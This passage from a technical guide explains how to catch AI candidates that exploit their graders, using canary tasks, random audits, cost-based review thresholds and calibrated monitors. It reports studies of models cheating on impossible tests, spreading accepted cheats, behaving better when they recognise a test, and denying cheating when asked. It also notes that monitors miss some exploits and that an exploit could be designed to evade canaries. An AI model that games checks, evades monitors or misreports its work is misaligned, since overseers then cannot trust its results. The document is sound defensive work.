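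In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created canaries systematically from two coding benchmarks by either changing the expected result of one test or adding a test that contradicted another. They instructed agents to follow the written specification when it conflicted with the tests. Without that instruction, an agent that satisfied the wrong test might be doing what it believed the user wanted. For GPT-5, the strictest instructions reduced the pass rate on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1%.

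The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. When one test result was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of those drawn from programming contests. Canaries should therefore resemble the candidate's real work. They should also vary in difficulty, because the evidence conflicts on how difficulty affects cheating. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier software tasks, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted shortcuts in puzzles, generally found more on harder puzzles.

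Canaries need testing too. Zhong and colleagues discarded any software task whose altered tests accepted the known correct solution or an unchanged program. But a test file that cannot run rejects both, so it passes this check. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed result and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. Developers can catch this fault by writing a cheat for each canary and confirming that the cheat passes.

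*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a variation in which a random value is hidden where an honest system has no reason to look. If the value appears in the candidate's output or tool calls, the candidate has read the hidden material, even if it failed the task. *Truthgate* (2026) records every tool call in a signed log that the agent can't reach, which would help a reviewer find out how a candidate passed a canary.

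A canary can reveal only exploits that work on the canary. Copying cached answers works on every case with a cached answer, so one canary was enough in Wahi's suite. The boilerplate that raised his AI judge's scores would not have helped with an impossible answer, so a canary would have missed it. Wahi also notes that an exploit could be designed to fail the canary to avoid detection, although he has not seen this happen.

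One canary is also too few for a system that cheats only occasionally. If a candidate cheats on a share *q* of tasks, independently from task to task, the chance that it passes at least one of *n* canaries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a candidate cheats on one task in five, a single canary has a 20% chance of revealing the cheating, and 14 canaries have a 95.6% chance.

### Random audits of approved candidates

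Random audits do not require guessing what an exploit looks like. Developers randomly select some of the candidates that raised no alarm, and a person examines each one as thoroughly as one that did. Without these audits, the developers would not know how many exploits the alarms miss.

Let the miss rate *m* be the share of these approved candidates that rely on an exploit. If the reviewer always recognizes an exploit, the chance of finding at least one in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To make that chance at least *c*, the number of audits must be at least

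*n* = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *m*).

| Miss rate | Audits for an 80% chance of finding one | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

For small miss rates, a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit takes about 3/*m* audits. A few clean audits prove little. By the same calculation, after 20 audits without an exploit, the miss rate could still be as high as 13.9% at the 95% confidence level.

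These figures assume a large supply of candidates. A team that has approved only 30 needs fewer audits, because each audit leaves fewer candidates unexamined. If three of the 30 rely on exploits, a miss rate of 10%, auditing 19 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. The table lists 29 audits for that miss rate.

Reviewers also miss exploits, especially when a candidate uses them rarely. If a reviewer recognizes an exploit with probability *d*, *m* × *d* replaces *m* in the formula. For example, if an exploit affects 2% of a candidate's outputs and the reviewer reads 50 outputs at random, the chance of seeing the exploit is 64%. If the reviewer always recognizes it when they see it, *d* is also 64%. With a miss rate of 5%, a 95% chance of finding at least one bad candidate then takes 93 audits instead of 59.

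Reading 149 outputs per candidate would reduce the number of audits to 62 but increase the total reading from 4,650 outputs to 9,238. Reading fewer outputs from more candidates is therefore more efficient, unless each audit takes a long time to set up.

A reviewer can also start with the outputs or actions that differ most from the incumbent's. In the *Hodoscope* tests on three benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues found the first confirmed exploit after reviewing an average of 1, 3 and 4 actions, compared with 6, 29 and 91 when they sampled at random. The exploits in those tests were distinctive, so part of each audit should still use a random sample, which can catch exploits that the incumbent shares.

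## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

After an alarm, an exploit is more likely but seldom certain. The developers must decide how likely an exploit has to be before they review the candidate, and how likely before they block it without a review. Both thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The disagreement score is only evidence about the probability of an exploit, so the same score can justify different actions for two teams, or for one team at different times.

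### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a cost of 1, a right answer has no cost, and declining has a cost of *c*. If the likeliest answer is right with probability *m*, giving it has an average cost of 1 − *m*, so the classifier should decline when 1 − *m* is at least *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which is to answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer "no" if it is below *c*, and decline in between. With a *c* of 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Applying the rule requires knowing only which of these ranges the probability falls in.

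Chow also showed how many errors extra refusals prevent. If the classifier answered a case that it only just declines, it would be wrong with probability *c*, so when *c* is 0.2, declining 100 more such cases prevents about 20 errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement, derives this rate as the slope of the curve of errors against refusals.

The rule needs two changes before it fits an adoption gate. It penalizes all errors equally, but adopting an exploit usually does far more harm than losing a sound candidate. It also sets a fixed penalty for declining to decide, but human reviewers make mistakes, so the penalty for sending them a case should depend on how likely an exploit is. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general version in which this penalty varies from case to case.

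### Two thresholds on the probability of an exploit

Suppose we measure losses in units of half a working day. A review takes a day, or 2 units. Losing a sound candidate means giving up an improvement worth 10 units. Missing an exploit leads to fifty days of repairs, or 100 units. Reviewers catch 90% of exploits and wrongly reject 5% of sound candidates. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate relies on an exploit.

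| Action | Cost if it relies on an exploit | Cost if it is sound | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Escalate | 2 + 10% of 100 = 12 | 2 + 5% of 10 = 2.5 | 2.5 + 9.5*p* |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |

Adopting and escalating cost the same when 100*p* = 2.5 + 9.5*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.028. Escalating and blocking cost the same when 2.5 + 9.5*p* = 10 − 10*p*, which gives about 0.385. The team should therefore adopt below 0.028, escalate between the two thresholds and block above 0.385.

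For other costs, let *M* be the cost of a miss, *L* the cost of a lost sound candidate and *R* the cost of a review. Let *d* be the share of exploits that reviewers catch and *w* the share of sound candidates they wrongly reject. Then

lower threshold = (*R* + *wL*) / (*dM* + *wL*)

upper threshold = ((1 − *w*)*L* − *R*) / ((1 − *w*)*L* + (1 − *d*)*M*).

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so a team doesn't have to express them in money.

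The lower threshold is only 0.028 because a miss costs fifty times as much as a review. At that threshold, about one borderline candidate in 36 relies on an exploit, so a reviewer who clears thirty in a row has not shown that the gate is too strict.

Blocking starts at 0.385, where most candidates are still sound, because reviewers let 10% of exploits through. If reviewers caught every exploit, this upper threshold would rise to 0.79. If a review cost more than about 7.7, escalation would never have the lowest expected cost, and the two thresholds would merge into one at 10/110, or 0.091.

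The penalty for losing a candidate, *L*, should reflect the candidate's real gain rather than its measured gain, which is partly luck. Halving *L* to 5 to allow for this barely changes the lower threshold but reduces the upper one to 0.19.

### What the same alarm means at different base rates

Suppose the disagreement alarm fires on 80% of candidates that rely on an exploit and on 10% of sound ones. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 candidates include 50 that rely on an exploit and 950 sound ones. The alarm fires on 40 of the first group and 95 of the second, so *p* after an alarm is 40/135, or about 0.30, and the team should escalate. Of the 865 candidates that don't trigger the alarm, 10 rely on an exploit, so *p* is about 0.012 and the team can adopt.

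If the base rate is 15% and the same graders disagree in the same way as before, the alarm fires on 120 candidates with exploits and 85 sound ones. *p* is then about 0.59 when the alarm fires and 0.038 when it doesn't. The team should block the candidates that set off the alarm and review the rest.

The example's costs and error rates imply the following actions over the whole range:

| Base rate | After an alarm | After silence |
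|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.35% to 7.2% | Escalate | Adopt |
| 7.2% to 11.3% | Block | Adopt |
| 11.3% to 73.8% | Block | Escalate |
| Above 73.8% | Block | Block |

At a base rate of 5%, this policy costs 1.72 per candidate on average, compared with 2.98 for reviewing every candidate and 5.00 for adopting every one. If the base rate rises to 15% and the team keeps its old rules, the average cost is 4.65 per candidate. Updating the rules for the new base rate would reduce it to 3.12.

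A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because a disagreement score far above the cut-off is stronger evidence of an exploit than one just above it. Developers can use the score itself by estimating, from labelled cases, how many times as common it is among candidates with exploits as among sound ones. At a base rate of 5%, review has the lowest expected loss once this ratio reaches 0.54, and blocking does once it reaches 11.9. At a base rate of 15%, these thresholds fall to 0.16 and 3.5. A candidate whose score has a ratio of 4 would therefore be reviewed at the lower base rate and blocked at the higher one.

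### Many candidates, one winner

If a search produces 50 sound candidates and the false-alarm rate is 10%, there will be five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.5%. An alarm in a large batch is therefore no reason to distrust the whole search. Batch size doesn't change the thresholds for each candidate, but it does raise the total cost of false alarms. At 2.5 each, they cost an average of 12.5 for this batch. A larger batch can also contain more candidates that rely on exploits, which makes it more likely that at least one goes undetected. If there are five such candidates and each has an independent 20% chance of raising no alarm, the chance of missing at least one is 67%.

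Teams can save reviews by applying the gate only to the winner, but they must then use the winner's base rate, which is higher. An exploit exists to raise the optimized metric, so candidates with exploits win more often than their numbers suggest. Suppose 5% of all candidates rely on an exploit, and that half of those beat the incumbent but only 10% of sound candidates do. The base rate among candidates that beat the incumbent is then

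(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 20.8%.

That is high enough for the team to review even a winner that grader disagreement didn't flag. In the extreme case where exploits always outscore honest work, the top-scoring of 16 candidates relies on an exploit 56% of the time.

The base rate can also rise during a search if later candidates build on earlier ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their submissions. With an empty record, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied the cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that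 had seen an empty record. The experiments measured single submissions, but an optimizer that shows its past candidates to the model writing the next one creates the same conditions. A base rate estimated from the first few rounds would then be too low for the later ones.

### How shared errors cap the detection rate

A disagreement alarm cannot fire on an exploit that every grader accepts. If all the graders accept the same 20% of exploits, the detection rate cannot exceed 80%, wherever the developers set the threshold. A 20% share is realistic for single outputs, since it matches Zhou and Lin's result for claims with altered numbers.

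Beyond that point, lowering the threshold makes silence from the alarm less reassuring. If the developers lower it until the alarm fires on half of all sound candidates, but detection stays at 80%, then at a base rate of 5%, *p* after silence rises from 0.012 to 0.021. This happens because the candidates that don't trigger the alarm include just as many exploits as before but fewer sound candidates.

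In the running example, exploits that raise no alarm account for 1.00 of the gate's average cost of 1.72. Halving the false-alarm rate would save only 0.12. A canary or stress test that caught half of the exploits that raise no alarm, without adding false alarms, would save 0.44.

Some material seems to be hard for many graders at once. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as exploit detectors on 5,021 responses and agent runs. For the four strongest models that completed every test, the share of exploits detected was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long runs with tools than on the other material. This suggests that a panel of these models would be weakest on the material that most resembles an agent's real work, although the collections differ in several ways and the figures don't show that the four models missed the same exploits.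 The weakest detector, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on those long runs than elsewhere, so its errors follow a different pattern.

### How often systems exploit their graders

Published cheating rates range from under 1% to over 80%, and nearly all are calculated over single runs. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 it reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8% of the time.

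The same model can have very different rates on different tests. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment, adding a sentence that identified it as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, but if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured rate will be misleadingly low.

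How often models cheat depends heavily on whether the task gives them an opportunity. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of reward hacking ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH*, which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated 76.1% of the time. Averaged over the models, the rate was 82.5% on the task with the most tempting leak and 16.3% on a classification task with no signal to learn. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the overall rate by only 6 percentage points.

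The base rate of cheating also rises with task difficulty. The agents in *Coding or Cheating?* rarely looked for a leaked answer on easy problems, but nearly every model did so on hard ones, even though the researchers had removed every copy of the answer. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. A team whose optimizer works on problems near the limit of the model's ability should therefore assume a higher base rate than the model's average.

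Closer audits also find more cheating. One earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). Kouremetis then audited each of 1,518 runs by 22 models. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although it increased cheating in four models. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for an audit, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cyber tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

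Exploits can account for most of a system's score. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

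The base rate that a gate needs is the share of candidates whose gain relies on an exploit, which none of these figures measures. But a rate per run does limit how much of a gain cheating can explain. If a candidate cheats on 0.8% of the test items, cheating can add at most 0.8 percentage points to its pass rate, so it cannot account for all of a 3-point gain. If the candidate cheats on 20% of the items, exploits could account for the whole gain.

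Few direct counts exist of how many candidates are exploits. Wahi's pipeline rejected or reversed five changes that look like exploits, about 10% of its roughly fifty proposals, and it may have missed others. On this evidence, 5% is a reasonable first guess at the base rate for a model that seldom cheats and has few chances to. For a search on hard coding tasks with visible tests, even 15% may be too low.

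### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

The 80% and 10% in the example are assumptions, and a detector's headline accuracy is a poor replacement for them. Quan and colleagues had each detector give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flagged everything above 50. At that cut-off, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2% to 35.3% across detectors. To compare detectors, developers should set the same false-alarm rate for every detector and measure how many exploits each one catches.

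*hacktrace* reports detection this way for single coding runs by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Its main detector combines features of the final files with the model's internal states, so it works only where developers can read those states. The table compares it with a detector that uses only the files and with a language model that is given the task and the final files and asked whether the agent took a shortcut.

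| Shortcuts caught at a false-alarm rate of | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states and file features | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| File features only | 44.0% | 74.6% | 93.6% |
| Prompted language model | 48.0% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

The prompted model did much worse than these averages on problems where the agent could edit the tests, catching only 6.2% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor in *Terminal Wrench* was a much stronger model, but it too missed over half the exploits when it could not read the agent's reasoning.

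The choice of column depends on costs. At a base rate of 5%, an extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting if it raises exploit detection by at least 0.54 points, the same ratio that marked the start of escalation for a disagreement score. Moving the prompted model from 1% to 5% false alarms raises detection by 7.6 points, or 1.9 points for each added point of false alarms, so the team should accept the extra alarms. For the combined detector, the same move raises detection by only 0.6 points, or 0.15 for each added point, so the team should stay at 1%.

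The shortcuts in *hacktrace* came mostly from prompts that told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt and tests that the agent couldn't edit, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. If a detector caught 70% of shortcuts with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 95% of its alarms would be correct at the 22% base rate, but only 39% at the 0.9% base rate. Where the agent could edit the tests, removing the phrase made no such difference, and 19.5% of runs still took a shortcut. The false-alarm rate also changed, as cut-offs that flagged 1% of honest runs in the original set flagged between 1.5% and 3.0% in the new set.

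To judge a whole candidate, the gate has to count flags across many outputs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, a sound candidate will collect about five flags over 500 outputs, and a rule that stopped any candidate with even one flag would stop 99.3% of sound ones. If the monitor also catches 68% of shortcuts, a candidate that cheats on 10% of items will collect about 39 flags, so even a mediocre monitor can tell it from a sound one. A candidate that cheats on only 1% of items will collect about eight, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a sound candidate's false alarms. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a sound candidate with an unusual coding style might set off many at once.

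### Working with ranges

Few teams know that a miss costs exactly 100 or that the base rate is exactly 5%, but often they don't need to. They can work out the best action at each end of the range and, if it is the same at both, take that action. Suppose the base rate is between 2% and 10%, and the other figures are as before. After silence, *p* is between 0.005 and 0.024. Both are below 0.028, so the team can adopt the system.

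After an alarm, *p* is between 0.14 and 0.47. The low end of that range favors escalating and the high end favors blocking. If the team can give an average for the base rate, it can decide on a single candidate, because *p* depends only on that average. With an average of 6%, *p* is 0.34, so the team should escalate. Without an average, the team can compare the worst outcomes. Escalating when blocking was right wastes at most 1.7 units, while blocking when escalating was right wastes up to 4.8, so escalating is safer.

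When a cost is uncertain, it is easier to find the value at which the best action changes than to estimate the cost itself. At a base rate of 5%, it is better to escalate after an alarm if a miss costs less than 158, and to block if it costs more. If there is no alarm, adopting the system is justified up to a cost of 240. A team that can agree only that a miss costs between 50 and 150 therefore doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range runs from 50 to 500, the high end deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because a few very costly misses can account for most of the average.

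The probabilities are also estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It proposes limiting how often the classifier may decline to classify a case, which requires neither probabilities nor costs. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites a less drastic remedy by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Developers can do something similar by adjusting a gate's two thresholds separately.

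A team that limits the number of reviews can still work out the cost of a miss that its limit implies. Suppose only one in 200 of the candidates that barely qualify for review relies on an exploit. With the other costs unchanged, this lower threshold of 0.005 makes sense only if a miss costs about 555. A team that believes a miss costs 100 is reviewing too many candidates.

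## Calibrating the threshold on labelled cases

A real team has to measure the two alarm rates that the cost example assumed. It can measure them on a *calibration set*, which consists of past systems whose true status people have established by other means. The team then uses the same set to choose the disagreement score that triggers the alarm.

### Sound systems, known exploits and planted exploits

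Sound candidates show how much the graders disagree when nothing is wrong, which determines the false-alarm rate. Most teams will take them from systems they adopted that have since worked well. This leaves out sound candidates the team rejected, often because they looked odd, so the set will understate how strange a sound candidate can look.

Some of the labels will also be wrong. In MALT, METR's (2025) dataset of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, reviewers confirmed 1,014 runs as benign. METR presumed another 8,229 benign without checking them all, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If unnoticed exploits with high disagreement scores enter the sound group, they raise the threshold. The alarm then catches fewer exploits. It also fires less often than intended on sound candidates, an effect that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference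 Data* (2025) analyses.

Known exploits are realistic, but they include only the ones somebody found. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and automated screening, and people then reviewed each one. A subtle exploit with an ordinary score and no telltale words would probably not be among them. The problem is worse if the gate's own graders found the exploits, because a disagreement alarm tested only on exploits found through disagreement would appear to catch all of them. Teams should therefore record how they found each exploit and give most weight to those that came from random audits or users' complaints.

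Planted exploits can cover types of cheating that are missing from the natural cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark of cheating by agents that run research experiments. When the instructions forbade cheating, agents rarely cheated, and they used only a few methods, such as fabricating results or picking favourable random seeds. The researchers therefore listed exploit types and inserted examples into agents' transcripts. The benchmark has 41 natural cases and 128 planted ones. Planting makes the label certain and lets researchers control the exploit's type and position, but it covers only exploits that someone has imagined. Planted cases may also be too easy to detect. METR warns that the misbehaviour it prompted, mostly deliberate underperformance, is often obvious.

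All of these examples are single runs. To plant an exploit in a whole candidate, a team can add something like a table of stored answers to a sound past system and have every grader score the result. Testing versions that cheat on 1%, 5% and 20% of items would show how widespread an exploit must be to trigger the alarm.

The team should report detection separately for natural and planted exploits. In a set with HackBench's proportions of the two, a gate that caught 98% of planted exploits and 60% of natural ones would catch 89% overall.

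Labelled exploits alone are not enough to calibrate the threshold, because a gate that flagged everything would catch them all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the equivalent point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a test succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure to provoke harm divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it still succeeds on 90% of unsafe models but also on 85% of safe ones, the same failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Likewise, when an adoption gate doesn't flag a system, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the gate flags exploits and how often it flags systems without them.

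### Risk and coverage

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) formally defines the two standard measures of selective prediction. *Coverage* is the share of cases that a system decides instead of deferring. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the cases it decides, which equals the error rate if every error counts equally.

Suppose a gate adopts every candidate that raises no alarm and sends the rest to a reviewer. With the alarm rates and the 5% base rate from the earlier example, it adopts 865 of 1,000 candidates without review, and 10 of those rely on an exploit, so its coverage is 86.5% and its risk is 1.2%. On a calibration set with 100 sound systems and 100 that rely on exploits, the same gate would adopt 90 of the sound systems and 20 of the others, so its coverage would be 55% and its risk 18%. These differences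 come entirely from the mix of cases. A team should therefore measure the two alarm rates separately and combine them with a realistic base rate. The mix in the calibration set is not evidence of that rate, and METR gives the same warning about MALT.

A stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods by their risk at the same coverage, since any method can look accurate if it answers only the easiest cases.

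*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows how steep the trade-off can be. The researchers asked small AI judges whether answers to factual questions were right, and let them search the web and then abstain if they were still unsure. The table gives the coverage of a 14-billion-parameter judge on two sets of questions.

| Limit on the error rate | Trivia questions | Questions that combine several facts |
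|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

With a 5% limit, nearly all the harder questions went to someone else. These figures are for single answers, but a gate with a strict limit and weak graders would also send most candidates to review.

### How Trust or Escalate chooses a threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for choosing such a threshold from labelled cases. Its judges compare two answers to the same request, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority of human annotators.

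The method starts by measuring the judge's confidence. The judge reads five comparisons with one annotator's choices, then predicts which of two new answers that annotator would choose. It repeats this for five annotators. Its confidence is the average probability of the favoured answer, which falls when the simulated annotators disagree. On general chat requests, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people. The gap fell from 21.7 points to 9.5. It was still only 11.3 points when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several sets of examples, and little from imitating real people.

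The search for a threshold then works as follows:

1. Run the judge on every calibration case, usually 500, and record its confidence and whether people agreed with it.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the cases above it and the judge's errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is still at least *δ*.
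4. If the bound is within the chosen limit *α*, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Let *α* and *δ* both be 10%. Even if the judge makes no errors, a threshold needs at least 22 cases above it to pass, because 0.9²² is just below 0.1. If 200 cases are above the threshold, the judge can make at most 14 errors, so the observed error rate must be 7% or lower to support a claim that the true rate is at most 10%.

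Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of choosing a bad one by luck to at most *δ*, however many there are, because the search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes its test. Badshah and colleagues instead search many pairs of thresholds for the best one. Their proof covers a pair fixed in advance, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs.

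To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange judges in a cascade that starts with a cheap model. If a judge's confidence in a case is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. They calibrate each judge's threshold only on cases that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each threshold search uses *δ*/3, so the chance that any judge's error rate exceeds the limit is at most *δ*. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the case gets no verdict.

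The table shows the cascade's results over 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with *δ* at 10%. The last two columns show the results of a simpler rule that uses GPT-4 alone and picks the lowest threshold whose observed error is within the limit, without allowing for sampling error.

| Task | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: runs on target | Simple rule: coverage | Simple rule: runs on target |
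|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The simple rule missed its target in about half of the runs, while the cascade met it in just over 90% with similar coverage. GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of chatbot comparisons when it had to decide all of them. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 verdict per case when it used five simulated annotators. Using one reduced that to 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

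These judges are old, but the threshold search works with any model. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeats the comparison on four datasets. Using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment never met an 85% target on two of them. The cascade with a learned measure of confidence met its targets most reliably on all four.

### What the guarantee covers

Calibration guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of calibration cases, the judges will disagree with the human majority on at most a share *α* of the cases they decide. If many teams each drew their own calibration set with *δ* at 10%, up to one team in ten could get a threshold that lets the disagreement rate exceed *α*.

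The guarantee does not cover cases that the judges decline, errors that the human majority makes, or new cases from a different population. The limit is also an average over all decided cases, so a judge could be wrong on 2% of summaries and 30% of programs and still meet a 10% limit if programs were rare enough.

The guarantee does not cover an adoption decision based on many such verdicts. Suppose the judges prefer the candidate in 55% of the comparisons they decide, and 10% of their verdicts are wrong. If all the errors favour the candidate, it should have won only 45%. An optimizer that exploits the judges' preferences will produce errors that favour the candidate.

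To get a guarantee about candidates, the team must calibrate on whole candidates, each with one label. The threshold search stays the same, but the 22 error-free cases would now be 22 adopted systems that later proved sound. The base-rate problem also applies again, because the error rate among adopted candidates depends on how many exploits reach the gate.

### What small samples allow

With few labelled systems, a test based on ranks can still control false alarms, and it needs no exploits at all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the general method. For a gate, the team calculates the disagreement score of each of *n* sound systems and of the new candidate. The result is

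*p* = (1 + number of sound systems that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*n* + 1).

The alarm fires if *p* is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. If the candidate is sound and resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so when ranked with 19 sound systems, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest.

The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so the lowest false-alarm rate the test can guarantee is 5% with 19 sound systems and 1% with 99. A team with only ten sound systems cannot guarantee a rate below 9.1% unless its alarm never fires. With 19 systems and a 5% limit, the alarm fires only if the candidate scores higher than all of them, so one sound system with an unusually high score can make the threshold too high to be useful. With 99 systems and the same limit, the alarm still fires when up to four of them score at least as high as the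 candidate.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of sound systems a team might have collected, but a team has only one set and will reuse it. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true rate across sets. With 19 systems and a 5% limit, one team in ten would have a true rate above 11.4%. With 99 systems, one in ten would exceed 7.9%. An unlucky team would see too many false alarms in every batch until it collected new reference systems.

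Setting an upper limit on a gate's miss rate requires testing it on known exploits. The calculation is the same as for random audits. If a gate catches all 60 of 60 known exploits, its miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. The table gives this upper limit for each result.

| Known exploits tested | None missed | One missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
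| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These figures come from the exact binomial calculation that Kaur recommends for such results. The usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is zero when the gate catches everything, which would imply that it can never miss. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. Few teams will have even 60 independent exploits of whole systems, so most will be left with a wide range of possible miss rates. A shortage of labelled pairs also made Afrin and Shihab's certificate for search uninformative.

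### Why many outputs do not make many systems

A team with 20 past systems might have 500 graded outputs from each, or 10,000 in all. Outputs from the same system tend to resemble each other, so they count as fewer than 10,000 independent cases. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes also applies to each system's outputs. If the correlation between outputs of the same system is 0.1, the 10,000 outputs are worth 196 independent ones. Grading ten times as many outputs from the same systems would raise that only to 200.

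Even 196 overstates the number of cases for an adoption gate, because the label records whether a system relies on an exploit and is the same for all of that system's outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. The team therefore has 20 cases, one per system. More outputs make each system's disagreement score more precise, but they cannot show how much the score varies among untested systems.

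Comparisons between models have the same limitation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, treats each model as one group when it ranks models. It reports that with only 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have one of 8 to 12%. MALT's 10,919 runs come from just 21 models.

Even separate candidates may not be independent. If an optimizer finds one exploit and builds 40 candidates on it, a team that catches all 40 learns little about whether it would catch other exploits. Kaur treats human testing the same way, counting a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is based on the model's last reply. A team should count separate discoveries of an exploit. It should also put all descendants of a candidate in the same set when it divides cases between setting the threshold and testing it.

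### Separate thresholds for different systems

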